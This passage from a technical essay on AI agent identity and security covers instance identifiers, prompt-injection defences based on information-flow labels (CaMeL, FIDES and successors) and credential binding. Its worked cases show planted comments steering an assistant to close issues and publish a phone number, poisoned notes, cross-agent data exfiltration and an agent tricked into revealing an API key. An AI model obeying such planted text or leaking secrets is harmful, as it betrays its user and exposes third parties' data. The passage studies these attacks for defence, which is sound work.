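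**An instance identifier should be independent of any key.** A key's fingerprint is unique and easy to produce, but sessions change keys routinely. If the fingerprint were the identifier, a tracker would treat the session as a new actor after each change and lose its history. An investigator also couldn't match a fingerprint to a session without a table connecting keys to sessions. McGuinness puts the fingerprint in a separate field of the token, where services that need it can still find it. A small drawback is that a refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again, remains tied to the old key, so a session with a new key needs an extra exchange to get new tokens.

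Carleton (2026) adds in *Workload Authorization Grant* that services must not infer meaning from the identifier. If a platform used names like finance/approver-7, a service might start allowing anything that begins with "finance", and whoever names the agents would then be granting permissions without knowing it. Carleton therefore makes the identifier opaque, puts the agent's display name in a separate field, and requires that renaming an agent not change its identifier.

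An instance identifier can also be too stable. If Alice's assistant used one identifier for two years, her tracker, pharmacy and bank could match their records of her even if none of them knew her name. McGuinness advises platforms to end an instance when the task or session it represents ends, and warns against an identifier that becomes a lasting pseudonym for the user.

An identifier can meet all these rules and still be misleading if the wrong person can obtain one. If an agent runs on Alice's laptop, a thief with her platform login can get the attester to issue a valid session in her name. McGuinness recommends logging every session issued and limiting how many each account can request.

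### Process, session or task

The proposals differ on how much one identifier should cover. McGuinness's blog counts a container, a function call or an installed copy of a program as an instance. It explicitly excludes a user session, which it treats as a link between a user and a running program. The May draft includes sessions among its examples. The July profile defines an agent instance as a specific agent session, task execution or runtime, so the platform chooses among them. Carleton's agents last much longer, and may persist for weeks or months. A customer creates one for each channel, code repository or pipeline.

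The identifier should let a service distinguish copies of an agent that may have read different things, and stop one without stopping the others. Two copies therefore need different identifiers if hostile text could have reached one but not the other. For most agents, this means one identifier per session (a single continuing conversation between the harness and the model).

| Unit | When it works | When it fails |
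|---|---|---|
| Process | Each session has a process or container to itself | One process serves many sessions, or one session passes through many processes |
| Session | The conversation has a clear beginning and end | The conversation never ends, so one identifier covers months of unrelated work |
| Task | The harness clears the model's inputs between tasks | Several tasks share a conversation, and text from the first is still there during the second |

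Some platforms run each turn of a conversation as a separate function call. Under the blog's definition, a forty-turn conversation would be forty instances. If the third turn read a hostile comment, the 37 later turns would also have that comment in their inputs, so blocking only the third instance would not help. Alice's platform should therefore identify the session, and log the process and the task as extra fields. The process matters if an attacker takes over a machine, and the task helps to reconstruct what Alice asked for.

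Platforms also restart, copy and reopen sessions. McGuinness covers the simple case, in which a session moves between machines and keeps its identifier. The other rows below apply the same hostile-text test and the rules on uniqueness and reassignment.

| Event | Identifier | What the platform should record |
|---|---|---|
| A process crashes and another continues the same conversation | Keep the old one | The new process and key |
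| A process restarts with an empty conversation | New | Nothing from before |
| The platform copies a session to share out the work | The original keeps its own, and the copy gets a new one | The original's identifier and the moment of copying |
| A session forks into two attempts, neither of them the main one | Two new ones, and the old one retires | The common parent |
| The platform reopens a saved conversation after its session has ended | New | The earlier session's identifier |
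| A fresh session loads notes that earlier sessions saved | New | Which notes, and which sessions wrote them |

The last column matters because a copy inherits everything its parent read before the fork. Both branches contain the stranger's comment if sess-9f2c opened it before forking, but only one does if the session forked first.

A reopened conversation is riskier. Suppose the tracker blocks sess-9f2c, and next week Alice reopens the same conversation under a new identifier. The conversation still contains the hostile comment, but the block doesn't cover the new identifier. The platform can prevent this by refusing to reopen a blocked session, or by applying the block to every later session that continues it. The tracker can't prevent it by itself, because the profile's claims describe the instance, platform, model and runtime environment but don't link a session to an earlier one.

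A system could keep the old identifier when a conversation reopens, since the context is the same. This would preserve the block automatically, but the identifier would last as long as the user keeps returning to the conversation, which would turn it into a pseudonym. Keeping it is reasonable where privacy matters little, such as for an agent that maintains a company's test servers.

Carleton's long-lived agents probably need two identifiers. A customer who gives the triage agent in the support channel permission to read tickets expects that permission to still work next month, so the agent needs a lasting name. But the agent may hold hundreds of conversations in that time, and a session identifier would distinguish a conversation that contains hostile text from one that doesn't, which the lasting name can't do.

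### Whether agents are ordinary workloads

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, argue that the industry already has most of the standards it needs. In their draft, an agent is a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools until it reaches a stopping condition. Each agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and short-lived credentials, and it gets permissions through OAuth. They call this model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) and define no new protocols.

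IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the draft's own side, explains the motive. It says that new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats, credential lifecycles and even the idea of a workload from first principles, but that no one had described how to assemble the existing standards.

Critics reply that those standards rest on assumptions that agents break. NHI Mgmt Group's *AIMS and agent identity* argues that identity management developed around human sessions and fixed services, and doesn't suit software that delegates and reconsiders its situation as it runs. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that current mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few handoffs, so they can't adequately express or verify authority that agents pass along repeatedly between organisations. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability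 for AI Agents*, want independent identities and credential management for agents. Ni and Liu work within WIMSE, and Reece addresses the WIMSE working group, so the critics mostly want to extend the standards rather than replace them.

AIMS has the better argument on the question of which copy is running. An operating system can identify the calling process whether or not it contains a language model, and a five-minute credential expires after five minutes in either case. The critics are right that agents raise new problems, but these mostly concern where an agent's authority came from and what it has read since it started, and a new way of identifying processes would solve neither.

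AIMS is less convincing about what goes in the token. The July 2026 text puts the agent's identity in the client_id field. If agents share a client_id, the tracker's owner can't tell them apart, but if each agent has its own, she again has to deal with thousands of unfamiliar clients. The draft mentions using a web address as the client_id, where the client publishes its own details. This removes the registrations but doesn't make the clients any more familiar.

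Carleton builds on AIMS but avoids this problem. The customer's administrator approves the platform's signing authority once. The authorization server then accepts agents it has never seen, based on that authority's signature, without registering them as clients. Carleton takes this approach because the employee who creates an agent usually has no right to set up credentials at the services the agent will use, so companies end up sharing one credential among all their agents.

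| Proposal | Where the agent's identifier goes | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | client_id | A working group has adopted it |
| McGuinness | The actor field when the agent acts for a user, or the subject field when it acts for itself | Individual draft |
| Carleton | The subject field, for agents that act for themselves | Individual draft |

The WIMSE working group has adopted AIMS as its own work, and the IETF's records now list Kasselman and colleagues' July text as replaced by the group's draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group can still change any part of that draft. The July text was informational, meaning that it gave advice on using standards and didn't set one. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, describes the *Workload Authorization Grant* as exploratory and not as the company's position.

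The WIMSE specifications that AIMS relies on are also unfinished. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven of them in June 2026, all drafts, and API Evangelist reported in September that none had been published in final form. SPIFFE is already widely used, so an operator who needs to identify processes today can start with it.

The tracker's owner has to find out which convention each authorization server follows, because a rule based on the client_id would identify the agent itself under AIMS but only the agent's platform under McGuinness's scheme.

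## Accounting for what the agent has read

Alice's session can run approved software under its own identifier and still close the wrong issues because of a comment it read.

### One session, two versions of a comment

Suppose Alice asks sess-9f2c to triage the open issues and close any duplicates. A stranger has commented on issue 4711 that it looks like the same bug as issue 4702. The assistant compares the two, agrees, and closes 4711.

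In a second version of the same morning, the stranger's comment says that the maintainers want automated assistants to close every issue about the login page, and to quote the customer's phone number from issue 4650 when they do. The model receives this in the same stream of text as Alice's request and treats it as part of the task. It closes nine issues and posts the phone number publicly.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's inputs that makes it follow someone other than its principal. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker leaves the text where the agent will fetch it, and direct when the attacker gets the text into the user's own message. They also list malicious data injection, in which the text contains no instructions, only a false value such as the wrong account number.

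The configuration hash, session identifier, key and user are the same in both runs because none of them depends on what the session reads. An investigator could verify all four and still not know which run they were examining.

Training the model to ignore instructions in fetched text, or putting a filter in front of the model, lowers the success rate of attacks but does not rule them out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past one combination of trained defences every time and past twelve other defences with similar ease. The alternative is to record where each piece of text came from and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

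### Labels that follow the text

Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published the model behind it in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to agents roughly as follows:

1. When text arrives, the harness attaches a label with two parts. One part states whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the text.
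2. When texts mix, the harness combines their labels. The mixture is untrusted if any ingredient is, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the mixture.
3. Whatever the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its input, since nobody can reliably tell which sentence influenced the output.
4. Before each tool call, the harness compares the label with the rule for that tool, and refuses the call if they don't fit.

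With t for trust and R for the set of permitted readers, step 2 is

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (the less trusted of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Costa and colleagues use two basic rules in step 4. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted label. When a call sends data, every recipient must be permitted to read that data.

Here is the second morning with labels, and with two internal documents that the session reads before it gets to the stranger's comment.

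| What the session reads | Label of the new text | Label of the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt and Alice's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone |
| Issue 4650, in which Bob recorded a customer's phone number | Trusted; Alice, Bob, Chen | Trusted; Alice, Bob, Chen |
| An internal release plan | Trusted; Alice, Bob, Dana | Trusted; Alice, Bob |
| The stranger's comment on issue 4711 | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; Alice, Bob |

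The model now outputs a call to close an issue. The harness blocks it because closing is consequential and the context is untrusted. The harness also blocks a call to post the phone number on a public page, because the public is not on the list of readers. It can allow a call to send Bob a summary because he was entitled to read everything in it, though the planted comment may have distorted the summary.

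But the first morning produces the same table, because the helpful comment also came from a stranger and gets the same label as the hostile one. The harness therefore refuses to close the duplicate that Alice wanted closed. Labels record where text came from, not whether it is malicious. That makes them hard for an attacker to manipulate, but a simple labelled agent can do very little after reading anything from outside. Most of the research since 2025 tries to recover the useful actions that this blocks.

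### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's, which is to use two models and let only one of them near untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example in which a user wants to message Bob about a meeting:

1. The first model, called privileged, sees the user's request and writes a small program in restricted Python. The program reads a channel's messages, extracts Bob's email address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
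2. An interpreter runs the program. The messages go into a variable, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. A second model, called quarantined, reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before it sends anything, it passes the call to a policy, which is a Python function that answers yes or no.

A planted message can't add a fourth line to the program, because the program was written before any model read the message. But it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The policy in step 4 is meant for this case, since it can refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

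This design works badly for triage. Alice's program would loop over the issues, ask the quarantined model whether each one is a duplicate, and close it if the answer is yes. The planted comment couldn't get the phone number published, because the program never publishes anything, but it could change the model's answer from no to yes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, and its definition of a secure plan permits it. A stricter policy could forbid closing an issue based on an untrusted answer, but then the assistant couldn't triage at all.

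The standard test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks planted in the data those tasks use. Each run measures the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks the agent completes. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

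Later reruns of CaMeL found similar security but much lower task completion. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, whose agent still calls tools and reads their results in the usual loop, completed 59, though CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the systems compared.

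*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traced much of the loss to CaMeL's policies by running the banking tasks with the policies off and then on. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 task runs without policies and 18 with them. Much of the protection in that test came from planning first. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the task's program would never contain, so it usually failed with or without policies.

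Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and then clears it if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so the flag doesn't get the balance's secret label, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retried failed programs in an ordinary loop outside the interpreter. Each refusal could leak one bit of a secret, and an attacker who could trigger enough retries could extract all of it.

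### FIDES hides what it must

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model calls a tool, sees the result and decides what to do next. The harness checks the label of each result and shows the result to the model unless adding it would make the context's label more restrictive. In that case, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

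The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. To send the three latest emails to a colleague, it calls the mail tool, gets back a variable name such as #read_emails_0, and puts that name in the message. The decision to send remains trusted because no email influenced it. For a summary, the model passes the variable to a quarantined model and forwards the answer without reading it.

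Some tasks depend on the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, the planning model must find out whether the email does. It can open the variable that holds the text, which makes the context untrusted from then on, or it can ask the quarantined model a question whose answer can only be "yes" or "no". FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a single untrusted bit where it would reject a paragraph, on the theory that one bit cannot carry an instruction.

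Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, against an attacker assumed to know the agent's tools. They averaged five runs and excluded attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
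| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows the simple labelled agent from Alice's example, which does about as badly as the example suggests. Hiding text recovers much of the loss everywhere except in travel, where most tools could run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

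The zeros depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That is a fair way to isolate the planner's effect, but an operator labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but descriptions that the harness downloads during a session need labels like any other outside text.

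### Where the results stand in late 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a small programming language whose label tracking they proved sound, with a computer checking the proofs. Randori writes its program and repairs it against simulated tools, so hostile text can't influence the repairs, and only then runs it for real. While planning, it may also decide in advance to trust particular data, which the field calls endorsement. The banking results with GPT-5.2 were:

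| System | Successful attacks | Task runs completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori, policies always on | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |

The attack totals differ because some of the CaMeL runs did not finish. With 16 distinct tasks, the margins of error are wide, but the gap between 36 and 18 is large.

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FIDES, extended FIDES into an agent called Prudentia. The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it triggers refusals it could have avoided. Prudentia gets the policies in its tool descriptions and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action, so endorsing an email that contains ten errands replaces ten approvals. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo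 tasks without asking a human anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential call.

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's program before it runs. If company policy requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network, and the program lacks that step, their tool finds the offending path and sends it back to the model for repair. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the adapted version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent. The adapted FIDES added 29.6 times, because it consults the planner again at every step with the full history. The system also had difficulty telling fake cookie banners from real ones.

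Meanwhile, models have become better at resisting attacks without added defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. With no defence around the model, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model they tried. Since a good model can now get a perfect score on these attacks without labels, the case for labels rests on attacks that no benchmark includes.

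Stronger models also lose less accuracy when they have to plan without seeing tool outputs. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding policies would lower it further.

### Information that informs and information that permits

The label "untrusted" is too coarse for most of what Alice's assistant reads. The assistant should use the stranger's remark that 4711 resembles 4702 but ignore the stranger's wish to have nine issues closed. Zhou and Zhang make this distinction by asking which decisions a source has the authority to make.

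In one example, a user permits an agent to send a report to a partner's contact, and a trusted directory supplies the contact's name. A document that the agent retrieves along the way contains a request to copy in a second person. Both texts are relevant to the task. The directory settles a choice that the user had already permitted, but the request would add a new disclosure, which a document's presence in the context can't authorize. The agent needs suitable evidence to settle an open choice, whereas widening its permission requires someone with the authority to do so.

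A hypothetical workflow from Zhou and Zhang exposes a weakness in the one-bit rule. The workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer is too short to contain an injection, but it decides whether confidential material leaves the company, so the source must be authorized to approve releases. FIDES limits how much an untrusted source can express, but an operator still has to decide what each source may determine.

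The same distinction helps with an attack that labels can't handle. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind, as was one of the two recorded in the CaMeL paper. The user did let the file determine the payment, so a system can either refuse the task or pay the attacker. As a middle course, Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the user authorise instructions from a source in advance, but only within a bounded set of actions. For the payment, that might mean existing payees and amounts up to €200.

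Alice's grant might let the assistant use comments to find possible duplicates, but close an issue only if it matches another open one. Nothing in a comment could change either rule.

### Notes from earlier sessions and shared channels

Suppose the assistant reads the planted comment on Monday, closes no issues, and saves a note that the maintainers want login issues closed. The following week, a new session loads the note and closes those issues. The new session reads nothing hostile in the tracker. Kim and colleagues define memory poisoning in terms of an attacker who can write directly to the agent's memory, but here the attacker needed no such access because the assistant wrote the note.

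The remedy is to store the label with the text. Under Costa and colleagues' scheme, anything a tool writes to storage gets the combined label of the call and the data behind it, so Monday's note is still labeled untrusted when the agent retrieves it. A platform that saves notes as plain text loses this label, and the note then appears alongside the system prompt as if the operator had written it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a summary can also merge a fact with an approval and obscure who approved what, and they propose linking each claim to its original source.

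Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the same loss between agents. They gave each of three agents CaMeL's protection and asked the lead agent to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The lead agent never read it, but its program pasted the summary into the request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents in separate fields, and the interpreter blocks data from the instruction field. This stopped the few attacks on the agent teams that had succeeded despite CaMeL's protection of individual agents.

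In a shared channel, the half of the label that lists permitted readers matters most. In the earlier example, the finance chief's agent can read salaries and answers questions in a channel. If only the finance chief and the head of personnel may read the salary file, a reply based on it can go only to them, so the harness refuses to post it in the channel. The harness has to check the channel's membership at the time of sending, because somebody may have joined since the question was asked.

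But once the salaries are in the agent's context, every later answer, even one about the office's opening hours, is restricted to the same two readers. Giving each person who asks a separate context avoids this and keeps one person's text from influencing the answer another person gets. For people who need to share a conversation, Costa and colleagues describe a variant in which the label lists everyone who could have written part of the text, and combining two labels merges their lists.

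### Is context part of the agent's identity?

Otsuka and colleagues include runtime state in an agent's identity, along with its configuration. A good reason to do so is that services check identity largely to know what to expect, and the planted comment changes the behavior of Alice's assistant more than a minor model upgrade would. If an upgrade changes the software identity, it seems odd for identity to stay the same after a complete change of purpose.

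An identifier that included a hash of the context would change with every message, so the tracker's rate limits and blocks would lapse each time. The owner also couldn't compare the context hash with an approved list, as she can with a configuration hash.

A more careful version would use the label instead of the hash, since a label may change only once or twice in a session. But thousands of sessions have the label "untrusted; anyone may read", so it is a poor identifier. It is still useful as a condition because it describes the session.

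Treating context as a changing property of a stable identity works better. The log can then record that sess-9f2c read untrusted text at 10:42 and asked to close an issue at 10:43. The tracker's block stays in force, and the system can reduce the session's permissions without issuing a new identifier.

A stable identifier can tempt people to keep trusting a session because they trusted it earlier, so the harness has to check the label at every call. Checking when the authorization server issues the token is too early, because Alice's session got its token before it read any issues. The tracker can't do the check alone because it has no record of what else the session has read. The platform could send the label with each request as one input to the tracker's access decision, but the tracker would then have to trust the label the platform sends or ask for attestation of the harness that computes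 it.

### When every label ends up restricted

Labels can only tighten, because each new text can remove permitted readers or lower trust but can't restore either. Over a long session, the agent therefore tends to be allowed to do less and less, until it can do almost nothing. Security researchers call this label creep, and *APPA* (2026) includes a proof that labels of this kind collapse over a run until further reading makes no difference.

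Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used simulations to test how far better design can prevent the sensitive label from spreading to other calls. They generated tasks of 20 interdependent tool calls, divided each task among five agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of all calls that ended up with the sensitive label. That share was highest when messages were routed through a central agent. With four sensitive calls, it was about five percentage points higher for a star-shaped team than for a team whose members could exchange messages directly wherever the task required it. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but no arrangement eliminated it.

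The simulation had no language model and no way to hide text or relax labels, so its results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for FIDES. They do show that an operator can't avoid label creep through arrangement alone and will need some way to relax labels.

One way to reduce label creep is to label more precisely. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent running the small Qwen3-8B model, it removed half of the label creep and let no attack call through an integrity policy. But the estimate can be wrong (its miss rate was 3.9% of episodes), so the operator gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

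The other way is to ask someone. Alice's platform could triage every issue in a fresh session, so that a comment on issue 4711 can't affect issue 4712, and collect the proposed closures in a list for Alice to review and approve once. People stop reading such requests if they get too many, so Prudentia is designed to ask rarely. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but don't let them release private data wholesale. The agent has to ask about each disclosure, because whether it is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

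### Mistakes on trusted input

An agent that reads only trusted text can still do the wrong thing. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread instructions and make unnecessary calls even without an attacker. In one of their test runs, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the dates and amounts, which were labeled trusted, while the harness hid the untrusted descriptions. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the descriptions. The policy allowed the call, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

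Planning ahead can introduce mistakes. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for nearby ones. The program kept running because its author had written it before seeing the reply.

A trusted label therefore means that no outsider influenced the decision, but the decision may still be a poor one. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit and argue that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not against error. To guard against error, the tracker's owner needs rules that apply whatever the session has read. She could cap the number of issues a session may close in an hour and make every closure easy to undo.

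## Separating the credential from its holder

The tracker can limit how many issues sess-9f2c closes only if it can identify which requests come from sess-9f2c. It receives only a request with a credential attached, and has to infer the sender from that.

### What a bearer token proves

API keys and ordinary access tokens are bearer credentials, meaning that they work for anyone who has a copy. If Alice's assistant sent an access token to the tracker, the tracker could confirm that the authorization server had issued it, that it hadn't expired, and that it granted permission to write issues. But these checks wouldn't show whether the sender was the session, another program on the same machine, an engineer who found the token in a log, or a thief.

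NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that API keys tend to give access to a whole service, whereas a bearer token can at least list what it permits. Developers leave both kinds of credential in configuration files and logs, where copies are easy to find. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's leaked secret and signed in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from the victim's key store.

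Deleting a leaked secret from the current version of the code doesn't help much. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and ran the same attack framework against it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that was removed from the code one commit after it was added.

These speeds weaken the case for relying on short lifetimes alone. Alice's token lasts thirty minutes, so a thief who copies it at a random moment has fifteen minutes left on average, while the attack in Microsoft's case needed five minutes.

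### DPoP and mutual TLS

A sender-constrained token works only with proof of possession of a particular private key, so a copy of the token is useless by itself. OAuth has two common ways to do this. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) adds a signed proof to each request. For Alice's session it works like this:

1. The session generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it asks for a token, it includes a proof, which is a short statement signed with the private key and accompanied by the public key.
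3. The authorization server checks the signature. It then puts a thumbprint (a hash of the public key) in the token.
4. For every call to the tracker, the session signs a new proof and sends it with the token. The proof states which request it belongs to and when the session made it, so a captured proof is of little use for anything else.
5. The tracker checks the token as usual, checks the proof's signature, and confirms that the proof's public key matches the thumbprint in the token.

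A thief who has only the token can generate a key and sign a valid proof with it, but the key's thumbprint won't match the one bound to the token. As McGuinness notes, this protects only services that enforce the check in step 5.

Mutual TLS moves the proof from the request to the connection. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally identifies only the server.

1. When the session connects to the authorization server, it presents a certificate of its own and signs part of the connection setup with the matching private key.
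2. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token.
3. The session connects to the tracker with the same certificate and sends the token over that connection.
4. The tracker compares the certificate on the connection with the hash in the token.

Both methods fail if the thief copies the private key along with the token. Storing the key in hardware that doesn't allow export prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the session's machine can still use the hardware to sign.

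### Why a key does not name an instance

A matching thumbprint proves that the sender controls the key that the authorization server bound the token to. It doesn't show who the sender is, because any program can generate a key. An attacker who steals the platform's own login credentials and can get a token with them can bind that token to a new key, and every proof will then match.

In McGuinness's example of the 80,000 stolen customer records, the DPoP proof matched too, so the company knew the right key had signed the request but not which copy of the planning agent held that key. The signed statement sent with a session's token request links the key to the session.

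Mutual TLS can do somewhat better than DPoP because a certificate may contain a name that a trusted issuer has verified, such as a SPIFFE identifier. But the certificate is presented over the connection, and the token contains only a hash of it. A service further along that receives only the token, or an auditor who reads it later, can't learn the name from that hash.

### Four ways to give the assistant access

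The platform could connect Alice's assistant to the tracker in at least four ways. They differ in what a thief could do with whatever the assistant holds and in what the assistant could do after reading a hostile comment.

| Arrangement | What a thief could do | What a misled agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's password | Anything Alice can do, until she changes the password | Anything Alice can do, including things unrelated to issues |
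| A service account shared by many agents | Anything the account can do, until someone replaces its key in every agent | The same, even in projects that Alice can't open |
| A short-lived token for this session | With a bearer token, whatever it permits until it expires; with a sender-constrained one, nothing without the key | Whatever the token permits |
| No tracker credential, because a broker makes the calls | Nothing at the tracker directly, but calls through the broker if the thief can pose as the session | Whatever the broker's rules allow |

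The second column depends mostly on how hard the credential is to copy. In the third column, the credential is where it should be and the harness signs everything correctly, so only narrower permissions help.

NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their passwords. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person, which makes this a form of impersonation. Running a coding agent under a developer's account on a laptop has much the same effect, though nobody hands over a password. The agent can reach whatever the account can reach, unless the developer confines it to a container. Agents can also ask the user for a password through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature for requesting more information during a task, though the feature comes with a warning against using it for anything sensitive.

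A misled agent may also give its credential away. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who found an exposed dashboard for an agent at METR, an AI research organisation, and prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR estimated were worth about $600,000. If the agent had revealed a sender-constrained token instead, the attacker could not have used it elsewhere, but could still have given the agent instructions through the dashboard.

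The harness can reduce this risk by attaching the credential to a request after the model writes it, so the secret never enters the context. That isn't enough for an agent that can run commands, because it may be able to read the harness's files.

A broker keeps the secret on another machine. To close issue 4711, the assistant sends a request to the broker, which checks its rules, adds the tracker's token, makes the call and returns the result. The assistant can't reveal the token because it never has it. But it still has to authenticate to the broker, and if it uses an API key, that key has the same bearer problem, since anyone who copies it can use it. A key that stays on the session's machine is a better choice.

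Brokers also collect secrets in one place. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* covers a campaign that Amazon disrupted in November 2026, in which attackers' agents extracted API keys from AI applications exposed to the internet. The targets named in the agents' records included gateways such as LiteLLM, which pass requests on to model providers. Amazon cautioned that the attackers may not have breached every target. A broker that stores keys for a hundred agents should be better protected than any one of them.

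### Agent identities without credentials

Companies use Microsoft's Entra ID to manage accounts and logins, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. Each agent has an account with an identifier, a display name and, optionally, a human sponsor who is accountable for the agent. The account has no password, key or certificate. A shared template, called the agent identity blueprint, holds the credentials for every agent created from it.

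Microsoft's example is a company with a "Sales Assistant Agent" blueprint and separate agents for North America, South America, startups and so on. When the North America agent needs access to something, the process described in Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* goes as follows:

1. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra and specifies which agent it wants to act as.
2. Entra returns an exchange token for that agent.
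3. The agent identity presents the exchange token and asks for access to a particular resource.
4. Entra checks that the exchange token came from this agent's own blueprint, and issues an access token in the agent's name.

Microsoft's overview of blueprints states in one sentence that each agent has its own credentials, but its section on credentials states that they are on the blueprint. The security firm Compass Security (2026) tested the product and could not add credentials to an agent identity.

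The design gives administrators fewer secrets to look after, and they can stop every agent of one kind by disabling its blueprint. However, the agents share the blueprint's credentials, and Compass Security concluded that a compromise of those credentials may affect every agent under the blueprint. The North America and startup agents can have different permissions, but someone with the blueprint's credential can get tokens for both, and each token will identify a real agent that had no part in the request. A blueprint can act only as its own agents, so a company could limit the damage by putting agents that make payments and agents that read calendars under separate blueprints.

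Microsoft warns against using client secrets, which are fixed strings, for blueprints in production. It recommends managed identities instead. Azure stores and replaces their credentials, so there is no client secret in a configuration file to leak.

A vendor can also publish one blueprint to many customers. The agents then exist in each customer's directory, while the blueprint's credential stays with the vendor. The customers therefore depend on how well the vendor guards it, as hundreds of companies discovered in 2025 with an older kind of integration.

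### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to other services, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. A company approved the connection once, and Drift kept the resulting OAuth tokens.

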